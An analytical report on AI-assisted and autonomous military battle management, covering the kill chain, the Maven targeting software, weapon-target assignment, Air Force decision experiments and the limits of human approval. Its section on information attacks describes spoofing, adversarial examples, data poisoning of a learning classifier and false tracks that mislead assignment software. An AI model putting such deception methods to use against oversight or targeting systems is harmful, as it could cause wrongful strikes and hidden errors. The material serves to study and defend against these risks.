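# Autonomous battle management faster than human oversight, and information attacks on it

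## What a battle management system does and what can go wrong with it

A battle management system is software that gathers sensor data, identifies possible targets, proposes or assigns weapons and tracks the result. Navies have used it for decades to defend ships against missiles, and armies and air forces now also use it to plan strikes on land. Soldiers call the steps from detecting a target to attacking it and assessing the effect the kill chain. The usual American list of those steps goes back to an October 1996 speech in which Gen. Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force Chief of Staff, predicted that early in the 21st century armed forces would be able to "find, fix or track, and target" any moving object on the planet. *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2000) recounts how "engage" and "assess" were added later.

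People who study this software worry that it can move through the chain faster than a person can check the steps, and that every step depends on information an enemy has good reason to falsify.

### One object through the kill chain

Suppose a warship's radar picks up an aircraft 40 kilometres away that is closing at 250 metres per second and would reach the ship in 160 seconds. Airliners and many cruise missiles fly at about that speed.

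Software does most of the detection. It separates an object's radar return from noise and opens a track, the system's record of that object's estimated position, speed and identity. People choose beforehand where to point the sensors and what counts as interesting. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, the U.S. Air Force's manual on choosing and attacking targets, tells commanders to anticipate what their sensors may find and not to ask for unfocused detection.

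The software then keeps the track up to date, usually from more than one source. A US Navy training text, *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, describes how the Ship Self-Defense System correlates detections from individual radars, from receivers that pick up other craft's emissions, and from "identification friend or foe" equipment, which queries an aircraft's transponder. Combining reports from several sensors or databases into one set of tracks is called sensor fusion. It spares the operator a lot of work, but the operator then looks at one symbol on a screen and may not see whether the reports behind it agreed.

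The next step is identification, which Air Force doctrine divides into three levels: whether the object is friend, foe or neutral; what type of platform it is; and, where possible, what it intends. Staff may infer intent from the object's track relative to friendly forces. Software can compare the object's speed, height and emissions with stored descriptions and propose an identification, which a person accepts or rejects. Because the judgment of intent depends partly on the track, an error in position or heading can lead staff to misjudge whether the object is hostile, and even a careful operator may not notice the mistake.

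How much a person contributes to the decision to attack depends on the time available. For a strike run from an air operations centre, staff review the rules of engagement, the law of war, the likely harm to civilians and the no-strike list, and obtain the required approval. The U.S. Air Force notes that this can be the lengthiest step. Even without AI, it can be much shorter when an armed drone finds a target with its own sensors, because the crew may skip the long coordination and approval process. On the ship, 160 seconds is too short for a staff review, so people do much of the deciding beforehand, and may do it before the aircraft appears on the radar. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for documents that describe ships' combat systems, covers a function through which people enter "doctrine", meaning rules that select and adjust the system's automated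 reactions to threats.

Assigning a weapon to a target is a matching problem (range, readiness, remaining ammunition), which software handles well. In *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*, Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) modelled a generic air-defence engagement. The system in their model chooses a course of action (which forces do what to which targets, and when) either automatically or, more slowly, with a person involved. Their work is a student project at the Naval Postgraduate School and models no fielded system, but it is a useful catalogue of what could fail. They wrote that air and missile defence did not use machine learning at the time.

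Air Force doctrine calls for staff to confirm that the target is hostile, send the attack order, and make sure the weapon's operator has received and understood it. In an automatic mode, the software launches the weapon, and a person can intervene only if there is still time.

Last comes battle damage assessment, the judgment of what the weapon hit and with what effect. In the model that Cruz and colleagues built, a "miss" message restarts the whole engagement and a "kill" message ends it, so a great deal hangs on one reading. "Misidentified miss as kill" is among the seven safety concerns that they list for this step. A short calculation on their loop shows why it matters. Let each interceptor destroy the target with probability p, and let the software misread a miss as a kill with probability q. Each round ends correctly with probability p, ends wrongly with probability (1 − p)q, and otherwise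 repeats. The share of engagements that end with a live threat on record as destroyed is then

(1 − p)q / [p + (1 − p)q].

With p = 0.7 and q = 0.05, that is about 2 percent. If an adversary can raise q to 0.5, it is about 18 percent. (The values of p and q are invented, and the formula assumes that the ship always has time to fire again and never misreads a kill as a miss.) The team traced all seven concerns at this step to equipment, programming or the operator's interaction with the machine. It traced none to an adversary, although a separate list of hazards common to all the systems includes network attacks and corrupt data.

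Haste makes each of these steps worse. The U.S. Air Force warns in a manual that compressing the decision cycle raises risk because it leaves too little time for coordination, and lists friendly fire, harm to non-combatants and duplicate attacks among the dangers. It also advises commanders to carry out the steps simultaneously where they can, since some targets must go from detection to attack in minutes. That saves time, but it allows work on a later step to begin before anyone has finished checking an earlier one.

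### Three kinds of system

Debates about these machines usually focus on the person's role. A person in the loop must approve each attack, while a person on the loop watches and can stop one. The distinction is useful, but it describes how a system is used more than what kind of system it is.

The oldest battle management systems are defensive systems with automatic modes. They include Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers; Patriot, a ground-based air-defence missile system; and close-in guns, which fire at missiles in the last moments before impact. NAVSEA, the US Navy command responsible for ships and their combat systems, says Aegis has automation that "minimizes operator dependency". The Ship Self-Defense System can recommend when to engage or, in automatic mode, fire weapons, jam and release decoys itself. Both modes use the same sensors and tracks, but a person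 is in the loop when the system only recommends and at most on the loop when it acts automatically. Governments have tolerated the automatic mode because it has a narrow use. The 2012 version of the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, but excluded people as targets.

A decision-support system recommends actions, but a person gives the order. Examples include the Maven Smart System, the US military's main AI targeting software; the Advanced Battle Management System, a US Air Force programme to connect sensors, command posts and weapons; and Delta, Ukraine's shared digital picture of the battlefield. Such software has existed since the 1970s, first as hand-built decision trees and now increasingly as models that learn from data (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026,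 *Stop Saying "AI"*).

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. The Pentagon's 2023 definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator supervises, so an air-defence system in automatic mode can qualify. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives two further examples: the Israeli Harpy, which has been able to detect and destroy radar emitters since the early 1990s, and the Russian V2U, a drone that Ukrainian intelligence says can complete the kill chain without an operator. It also describes the American Altius drones, which could apparently run the whole mission alone but are semi-autonomous because of how people choose to use them; their maker said in 2023 that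 an operator makes the final call. American policy does not compel that choice, and Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the supposed requirement for a human in the loop a myth.

Decision-support systems can be unsafe even when a person approves every attack, partly because there may be too few people to check each target properly. Suppose software nominates 60 targets an hour and a proper check of each takes ten minutes. The unit needs ten people who do nothing else. With three people, either the queue grows or each check shrinks to three minutes. If the checks shrink, a person still approves every strike, so the unit complies with any rule that requires only human approval. These numbers are also made up, but real operations are large enough for this to be a pressing concern. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the United States used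 Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran.

The rest of the reason is psychological. Wood and colleagues argue that the way a system frames its recommendations can predispose people to accept them, even when the decision is formally theirs. They think target recommendation is especially fraught because it lets people hand over the choice of whom to kill, whereas the problems with autonomous weapons are more often about reliability. CSIS, by contrast, argues that Maven speeds up targeting without any loss of rigour, because the software gathers and sorts data that analysts once assembled by hand. That is a reasonable argument, but CSIS's figures measure output and staff numbers, not how often the faster process picks the wrong target.

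### Where false information gets in

An information attack deliberately makes a system act on false, missing or altered information. In *AI and International Security*, a 2023 study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, Puscas separates these attacks from unintended safety failures and from problems in how people work with the machine. She divides the attacks as computer security does. Integrity attacks corrupt information, availability attacks block it, and confidentiality attacks steal it. The first two fit the definition used here, while confidentiality attacks matter mainly because they help an adversary prepare the other two.

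The ship's aircraft offers an adversary five places to interfere.

- **Sensors.** Spoofing sends a false signal that a receiver accepts as real; jamming merely blocks the real one. Jamming tends to announce itself. A good spoof looks like a normal reading.
- **Trained models.** An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misreads it. Data poisoning works earlier, on the data from which the model learns. Cruz and colleagues imagine an enemy who repeatedly sends small, harmless swarms of drones until a learning system classes them as non-hostile, and then sends an armed swarm that looks the same.
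- **Stored data.** No-strike lists and target databases can be wrong with no enemy involved. The U.S. Air Force warns that when units improvise their own identification numbers for targets during combat, the confusion can lead to targeting errors. An intruder who changed an entry could produce much the same result.
- **Communications.** Command posts pass each other tracks and orders over data links. A false or delayed message can mislead a system whose own sensors are working perfectly.
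- **The operator's beliefs.** A forged report that an attack is coming makes an ambiguous track look hostile. A run of false alarms has the opposite effect, and teaches the crew to dismiss a correct warning.

Sensor fusion may expose a false signal when a second, independent sensor gives a conflicting report. But once the software has merged a false report into a track and sent that track to other units, those units may treat it as confirmed. The same aircraft then appears on several screens, which looks like several sightings instead of one.

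### Harm that nobody recognises

When an engagement goes wrong, an attack and an accident can look identical to the crew, because the first sign of either might be the same wrong label on a screen. The 2012 Pentagon directive, which the Federation of American Scientists excerpted, lists human error, malfunctions, coding errors and enemy cyber attacks together as causes of failure.

An unrecognised adverse outcome is harm that those responsible either do not notice or attribute to the wrong cause. Suppose that the aircraft was an airliner and that false data made it look like a missile. The harm could then go unrecognised in three ways. In harm recorded as success, the system may log a destroyed threat, and nobody looks further. This is probably the worst form for later operations, because commanders go on trusting the source that misled them and developers may train the next version on the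 mistake. In harm recorded as ordinary error, the navy learns what it hit, but its investigators blame a tired operator or a software fault, so they retrain the operator and leave the entry point open. In harm blamed on the wrong party, the investigators find signs of deception but attribute it to a state that had no part in it, or the public blames a third country's forces for the shot, and retaliation falls on someone who did nothing.

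People can notice any of this only if they keep watching a system after they have fielded it. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, and three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor theirs after deployment. That is discouraging, but the survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, some were at an early stage, and the three may still be monitored.

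### The chain of claims

The concern about fast battle management is that speed weakens checking, weak checking lets false information through, and the resulting harm may go unnoticed or spread. Any of these steps might not hold. Speed might improve checking if software takes over the gathering of data and commanders leave the saved time to the analysts. Whether commanders do so or ask for more targets instead depends more on the army than on the software. A well-made false signal might also fool a person with a whole day to study it, in which case slowing down would delay decisions with little benefit. Whether harm goes unnoticed depends largely on where the assessment gets its evidence. Sensors that the deception didn't affect could reveal the error within minutes, while an assessment that reuses the same fused track will probably repeat it.

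## How software shortens the time from detection to strike

Before the US military had the Maven Smart System, much of the delay between detecting a target and striking it came from moving information between computers. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven (the Pentagon programme behind the software), said in March 2026 that analysts used to spend about 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the same month that the work had taken eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. CSIS quotes both men. By September Stanley was giving the number of systems as "six, eight, ten" (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). These figures are loose and come from people who have been in charge of the programme, but the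 general picture is believable, and software can save a lot of time just by putting everything on one screen.

### Maven step by step

Maven starts with data feeds. The version that US Central Command ran for the Middle East drew on 179 sources in 2024, according to Katrina Manson's book on the project, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has since grown a lot. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* lists satellite imagery, drone video, radar, infrared sensors, intercepted signals and location data among them. Maven also takes in about 6 million pages of text a day, according to defense officials cited in UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units*. That is roughly 70 pages a second, so analysts can see only what the software picks out. Some of the 179 sources may not be independent, since several feeds can pass on the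 same original observation.

Next, computer-vision models trained on millions of labelled pictures search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that might be a target. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones. The volume of imagery helps explain why the military wanted these models. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of the company's images. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery for the US government and built many of the models, claims in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that they now "meet or exceed" human accuracy. Even if that is true for ordinary images, it may not be true for images that an enemy has altered.

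An analyst is supposed to check the label in the box. If the label looks right, the object can become a target nomination, a proposal that commanders consider attacking it. When the user selects the object, the AI Asset Tasking Recommender proposes which aircraft or other weapon to send and which munition to use. The user can compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel, then order the strike and watch the result through the surveillance feeds without leaving the program.

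A person still gives that order. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that officers "supposedly" review every target first, and his caution seems fair, since outsiders cannot watch these reviews. The software saves time mostly before the review and does not make a lawyer or a commander think faster. As the other steps shrink, review takes up a growing share of the total time and becomes the obvious place to look for more time to save.

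The language model was added last. In November 2024 Palantir, the company that integrates Maven, announced a partnership to put Anthropic's language model, Claude, on classified networks. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Manson that such models help analysts interpret what an enemy intends, develop courses of action, and find patterns over time in thousands of detections. According to Klare, commanders can also ask the system for a list of targets of a given type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, ranked by strategic importance. After a strike, the system can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. This last use matters most for the problem of false information, because a wrong damage report could shape the next set of targets before anyone questions it.

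An anonymous NGA official told Manson that the language model makes targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision, but nobody outside the programme can check that claim.

The model in Maven is also changing. Anthropic refused to permit "any lawful use" of Claude or to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk, which requires military vendors to remove Claude from their Pentagon work. Anthropic is challenging the label in court. CSIS thought it unclear which company's model would replace Claude in Maven. A different model will probably make different mistakes, so what users have learned about when to distrust Claude may not apply to its replacement.

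Some intelligence already reaches commanders without any person having worked on it. In June 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, Vice Adm. Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, said that the agency was circulating such products under a standard notice that the contents had "not been touched by human hands". The claim that this would begin in June 2026 therefore puts the date at least a year too late, though something narrower may have started then. These are intelligence products, not strike orders. The notice is useful to a commander who reads the product itself. If software merges a detection from the product with other reports into a track, the notice helps only if it stays attached.

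### What the output figures measure

The best-known figure for Maven, 1,000 targeting recommendations an hour, is poorly sourced. Tom's Hardware, relying on The Register, attributes it to Whitworth, whom it describes as NGA director, speaking at a Palantir conference in March 2026. But *AI blueprint coming soon to NGA to help operationalize GEOINT* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that NGA had had a new director since November 2025, so Tom's Hardware must have either his title or the date wrong. The number could still be right, but it doesn't measure how many of the recommendations would be any good.

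The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises, which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran in 2023 and 2024. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a targeting cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in Operation Iraqi Freedom, the war that began in 2003. The older cell was working in a real war against an enemy who was trying to hide, and the figure of 20 presumably excludes the people who built the models and labelled the pictures. I would guess that the saving in staff is still large even after a generous correction for these differences. If 20 people had to review the 1,000 recommendations an hour in the previous claim, each recommendation would get 72 seconds of one person's attention, and the 20 could do nothing else.

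CSIS reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which it calls ten times what was possible before Maven. Tom's Hardware, citing SpaceNews, makes the weaker claim that Maven "enabled processing" of 1,000 targets in that time. Defense officials put the total for the first 96 hours at more than 2,000, according to UA.News. If both numbers are about right, the pace fell by two thirds after the first day, to about 330 targets a day. The most likely explanation is that staff had prepared much of the first day's list before the war. In that case, the first day's strikes are better evidence of how fast American forces can carry out a plan than of how fast Maven can find targets.

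For the longer campaign, Klare cites a White House statement of 8 April that the US military struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In September Stanley told a conference that Maven had helped to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is the White House's figure for all American strikes, so Stanley was crediting Maven with a part in every one. "Helped" might mean that Maven found the target, or only that it showed the target on a map. A count of strikes also includes mistakes, such as the apparent American strike on a girls' school in Minab on the first day.

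The campaign struck an average of about 14 targets an hour. If Maven really can produce 1,000 recommendations an hour, it could produce about 70 for every target struck. So a shortage of recommendations probably didn't limit the campaign's pace. Aircraft and munitions are more likely limits, and one hopes that review of the recommendations was also one.

James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said at the same conference that Maven had grown from about 50,000 users in January to over 100,000, and in October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Many of these users will never choose a target, since the Pentagon also wants to use Maven for supply chains, readiness and budgeting (ExecutiveGov, *Cameron Stanley*).

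### Matching weapons to targets

Once there are several targets and several weapons, someone or something has to decide which weapon goes where. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem and have worked on it since the 1950s. In the standard version, the defender chooses the numbers x_ij to minimise

Σ_i V_i Π_j (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij).

Here i runs over the threats and j over the types of weapon. V_i is the value of threat i, for example the damage it would do if it got through. The defender fires x_ij weapons of type j at threat i, and each has probability p_ij of destroying it. Each weapon fails with probability 1 − p_ij, so if the shots succeed or fail independently, all x_ij fail with probability (1 − p_ij)^(x_ij). The product over weapon types is the probability that the threat survives, and the sum is the expected damage. The x_ij must be whole numbers, and the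 defender can't fire more weapons of any type than it has. For an attacker, V_i is the value of enemy target i, and the sum is the expected total value of the surviving targets.

If each of 20 different weapons must be assigned to one of 10 threats, there are 10^20 possible assignments. No known method finds the best one quickly in every large case (the problem is NP-hard), but approximate methods often come close within seconds.

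Suppose a ship's software assigns interceptors to minimize expected damage. The ship has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying its target, and two missiles are approaching with damage values of 10 and 4. The best choice is to fire two interceptors at the first missile and one at the second, which leaves an expected damage of 10 × 0.3² + 4 × 0.3 = 2.1. If an adversary creates a false track that looks like a third missile, also worth 10, the software's best choice becomes one interceptor for each track. Expected damage from the two real missiles then doubles to 10 × 0.3 + 4 × 0.3 = 4.2. The software has calculated correctly from a false list of threats, so the crew could not detect the error by checking the calculation.

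People also have to supply the values V_i, which are judgments about what matters. The formula includes harm to civilians only if someone adds it, for instance through a rule that sets x_ij to zero for certain targets.

### The Air Force's experiments

Since 2025 the US Air Force has tested software on this problem and related ones in a series of experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Programmers from companies and the Air Force build tools alongside the battle managers who try them in a simulated war.

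American and Canadian staff took part in DASH-1 in April 2025, according to CSIAC's *Air Force DASH Sprint Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming for Faster Battle Management Decisions* (2025). They worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. The Air Force claimed that the tools made decisions seven times faster and produced three times as many valid solutions, with machine errors "on par with human error", according to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*. Because the AI run came second, some of the gain may have come from practice.

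DASH-2, in July 2025, tested what the Air Force calls "match effectors", which means choosing the best available weapon for an identified target. This resembles the assignment problem but is more complicated, since a battle manager may also need a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link. Maj. Gen. Robert Claude told reporters that staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes and the software ten in "roughly eight seconds". Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) gives the difference as 400-fold in plans per minute. In elapsed time it is 120-fold. Col. John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, described the machines' recommendations as sixteen times faster, according to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*. All three ratios describe the same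 experiment, so a quoted ratio is unclear unless the source explains what was measured.

The accounts of accuracy differ as well. The general said that the software's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that the errors were subtle, such as failing to pick the right sensor for the weather. The official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, describes accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both can be true if the people also made many mistakes, but Henley gives no error rate for them. She does report that one tool's recommendations were valid 70 percent of the time and that a single fix would have raised this above 90 percent.

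A 70 percent validity rate is more worrying when the software produces many solutions. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 70 percent validity, 6,000 solutions would include 1,800 bad ones, or 90 for each problem. It is unclear whether the tool with the 70 percent rate was one of these two. The tools rank their solutions, so a battle manager needs to look at only the first few, but the ranking then largely determines what the manager considers. The headline ratios also leave out the time spent checking. If a person needs two minutes to check a plan properly, checking ten takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff took to write three of their own.

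DASH-3 followed in September 2025, with British staff joining the Americans and Canadians. It required fuller plans, including routes, fuel, timing and supporting forces. People took about 19 minutes, and evaluators judged 48 percent of their options viable and tactically valid. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took under a minute and the best tool scored 97 percent. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning confident but false outputs.

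This is the most impressive result in the series, and probably the least fair comparison. It compares the best of several tools with the human plans as a whole, and Henley gives no average for the tools. The Air Force had deliberately made the scenario unfamiliar. Most of the staff knew air operations, but they had an hour to solve problems that also involved ships, space and electronic warfare. One was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of documents beforehand, which people, unlike the software, forgot under pressure. The company behind the 97 percent tool had reworked all the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the narrative text into a form its software could use. Ohlund volunteered most of these caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’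 experiment*. He added that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use and that producing courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

The simulation also left out weather. Organisers announced its effects by hand, for example by telling the players that an airfield had closed. The general's example of the subtle errors in DASH-2 was a failure to allow for the weather, so a known weakness remains largely untested.

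The Air Force has run at least two more experiments in 2026. The one in May combined three functions: deciding what actions are possible against a target, matching a weapon to it, and building a plan around the match. One captain said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take, Henley reports in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. That is one officer's impression after a week of practice, and Ohlund said that analysis of the data was still under way, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Even so, five or six is close to the sevenfold gain in DASH-1 and far below 400. Both smaller figures describe people working with the software, and they are probably the better guide to what a headquarters would gain.

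No published figure yet shows how much accuracy is lost when tools are joined. If three tools are each right 90 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 73 percent of the time. A later tool might correct an earlier one's mistake, or it might produce a sensible plan for the wrong action.

The second 2026 experiment, in July, again combined recommendations for action with rapid plan generation, according to a caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration*. The organisers changed the rules of engagement during the scenario. Henley's article of the same title gives no figures for speed or accuracy.

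Neither the Air Force's accounts of these experiments nor the press coverage mentions false sensor readings, forged messages or any other deceptive input, though a few details hint at something close. One problem in DASH-3 was to investigate an anomalous electromagnetic signal. In May 2026 a Space Force officer spoke of contested electromagnetic environments, which usually means jamming and could include deception. The July event involved an officer from the 57th Space Aggressor Squadron, a unit that plays the enemy in exercises, and Ohlund said that the event had focused on game theory and "ambiguous problems". The Air Force may therefore have tested deception without disclosing it, and it would have reason for secrecy if some of the tricks worked. But the published scores are not evidence that the tools can cope with deception. The 97 percent score came from data that a company had tidied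 by hand, and tidying may remove the inconsistencies that would reveal a false report.

### Forced speed and chosen speed

Some targets leave no time for a slower process. A ship's radar can't detect a sea-skimming missile until it comes over the horizon, at a distance of about 4.12(√h₁ + √h₂) km, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile in metres. The factor 4.12 allows for atmospheric bending of radar waves. With the radar at 18 metres and the missile at 5 metres, the distance is about 27 km, which the missile covers in 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, or 30 seconds at 900 metres per second.

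The crew has less time than that to act. To hit the missile at least 5 km from the ship with an interceptor that averages 900 metres per second, the crew would have to launch within about 68 seconds against the slower missile and 19 seconds against the faster one. To leave time for a second attempt, it would have to fire the first shot even earlier. A person might be able to veto an obvious mistake in 19 seconds, but would hardly have time to investigate an ambiguous one.

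Even here, how much checking the ship's crew can do depends partly on earlier decisions, such as whether to keep a radar aircraft overhead. At 3,000 metres, such an aircraft has a radar horizon of about 235 km against the same missile. If the radar can distinguish the missile from the waves, this gives 13 minutes of warning for a missile travelling at 300 metres per second.

At the other extreme, staff can study a fixed building for days because it will still be there. Mobile missile launchers fall between the two. A launcher that is about to drive off or fire imposes a deadline, perhaps of minutes, while one parked in a known depot may not. Maven handles all of these targets through the same interface, so its ability to process a target in minutes does not show that the target had to be processed that quickly.

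Commanders have reasons to hurry even against targets that can't move. Adm. Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said during the Iran war that AI helped leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react", and American officials value quick retargeting because it stops an enemy from rebuilding, as Klare reports. Surprise is another good reason, since an enemy who survives the first hour will disperse whatever can move. But these are mostly reasons to carry out the strikes quickly, and staff can still spend months checking a target list before forces attack everything on it in a day. The White House's 13,000 targets included about 1,450 from Iran's industrial base. Factories can rarely be moved overnight, so another day spent checking most of those targets would probably have done little harm to the campaign.

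An extra hour of review for each of 340 targets a day would have taken about 43 people working eight-hour shifts. That is not an extraordinary number beside the more than 2,000 staff in the targeting cell for Iraq, though good reviewers are scarce and some targets would need far more than an hour. If Maven saves even a fraction of the labour its supporters claim, an army could use the savings to staff the extra review and still work faster than it did in 2003. It could instead cut staff or ask for more targets.

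## Why human approval can stop working as a check

In September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a human rights commission of the US House of Representatives that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person who presses it may not have enough information, time or ability to challenge what the system recommends (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

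For human approval to work as a check, the reviewer generally needs time to examine the recommendation, some information that did not go into it, and the skill to judge what that information means. The reviewer also needs authority to refuse that can be used in practice. An officer whose commander counts strikes per day may have the legal power to say no but very little reason to use it. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, argues that a person placed at the end of the process may provide only the appearance of control. She adds that focusing on this last step draws attention away from earlier ones, such as preparing the data.

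Human reviewers catch fewer of the software's errors when they have no independent information. Suppose a share e of the software's recommendations are wrong and the reviewer approves a share m of those. The share of all recommendations that are both wrong and approved is then e × m. If e is 5 percent and m is 20 percent, 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the reviewer approves 10 of them. If an adversary plants a false track and the reviewer's screen shows only that track, nothing on the screen contradicts the recommendation, so m rises towards 100 percent and the reviewer approves nearly all 50. An attack of this kind also raises e.

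### The time budget

The figure of 1,000 recommendations an hour is poorly sourced, but at that rate 20 reviewers would have 1.2 minutes for each one. If a proper review takes five minutes, the team can review 240 an hour, and the backlog grows by 760 an hour. After an eight-hour shift, more than 6,000 recommendations are waiting. The team would need 84 reviewers to keep up. These figures are illustrative, and the five minutes in particular is a guess.

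A real team would avoid a backlog of 6,000 recommendations, perhaps by checking only those the software ranks highest, spending 1.2 minutes on every recommendation, or approving similar targets in batches.

Reviewers have much more time per decision if they check only the strikes carried out, not every recommendation. At the Iran campaign's average of about 14 targets an hour, the same 20 people would have had about 86 minutes for each. On the first day, with 1,000 targets in 24 hours, they would have had 29 minutes. So for planned strikes, time probably runs short only when staff must review most of what the software proposes, when targets arrive in bursts, or when the commander assigns very few people to review. More staff can clear a backlog, but in air defence they can't extend the time available for a single engagement.

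### Experiments on bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error, rejecting a machine's advice when it is sound. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for both in a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an adversary's by a few visible features. They practised five times with feedback and then identified ten more aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestions were randomly assigned to be right or wrong.

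People with the least background in AI changed their answer after the AI's advice about 20 percent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 percent among people who knew somewhat more and fell to 16 percent among those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to beginners' overconfidence.

That may be so, but the measure counts a switch to the right answer the same as a switch to the wrong one. The participants also did little better than chance, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds when guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing should probably take the advice of a system that has "undergone extensive testing", which is how the survey described half of the advisers. Among those advisers, the human analyst changed more minds than the AI, so some of the apparent trust in machines may be ordinary deference to advice.

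In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a later study of the first of these problems, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the original survey. To measure bias, they used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. Across all these trials, including those in which the AI was right, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 9.0 percent of the time and the cadets 3.9 percent. When the AI was wrong, the public followed it 18.2 percent of the time (95 percent confidence interval 15.0 to 21.3) and the cadets 8.3 percent (4.4 to 12.1), after adjustment for differences such as age, sex and background in AI.

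This is the best direct evidence so far that people with military training resist bad advice from software better than civilians do, but it is weak. The cadets' rate is based on only 20 errors. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and the public had taken it in 2022, three years before the cadets did. The cadets typically spent 12 minutes on it, with no lives at stake and nobody waiting for their answers.

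The practice scores suggest that both groups endorsed more of the AI's errors because they couldn't identify the aircraft than because they deferred to the AI. Cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the matched public 52 percent. If those scores carried over to the later rounds, cadets who received wrong advice would already have agreed with it about 23 percent of the time and would have switched to it another 8 percent. By this rough estimate, cadets would have endorsed about 31 percent of the AI's errors and the public about 66 percent. Teaching reviewers to be suspicious of software would help reduce the switching, but reducing their own misidentifications would take better training in the task or better pictures.

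The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for an extensively tested adviser as for one still in testing, and hardly distinguished between AI and human advisers. Kahn and colleagues reasonably treat this as good calibration. Trust based on testing would be less useful under attack, because a system that passed all its tests keeps its good reputation while an adversary feeds it false data.

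Kahn and colleagues also report the opposite error, algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice. They found it in 45.1 percent of trials for the public and 44.4 percent for the cadets, far more often than people accepted bad advice. These figures seem to include people who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change, because the number of trials is about what one would expect if the calculation included every easy round with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. The 2023 survey gives weaker but less ambiguous evidence of aversion, since people who knew least about AI were somewhat less willing to change their answers than people who knew a little.

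### Watching a system that is usually right

In both surveys the adviser made frequent mistakes. Reviewing is probably harder in a headquarters, where a person may spend months with software that is nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review of experiments, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

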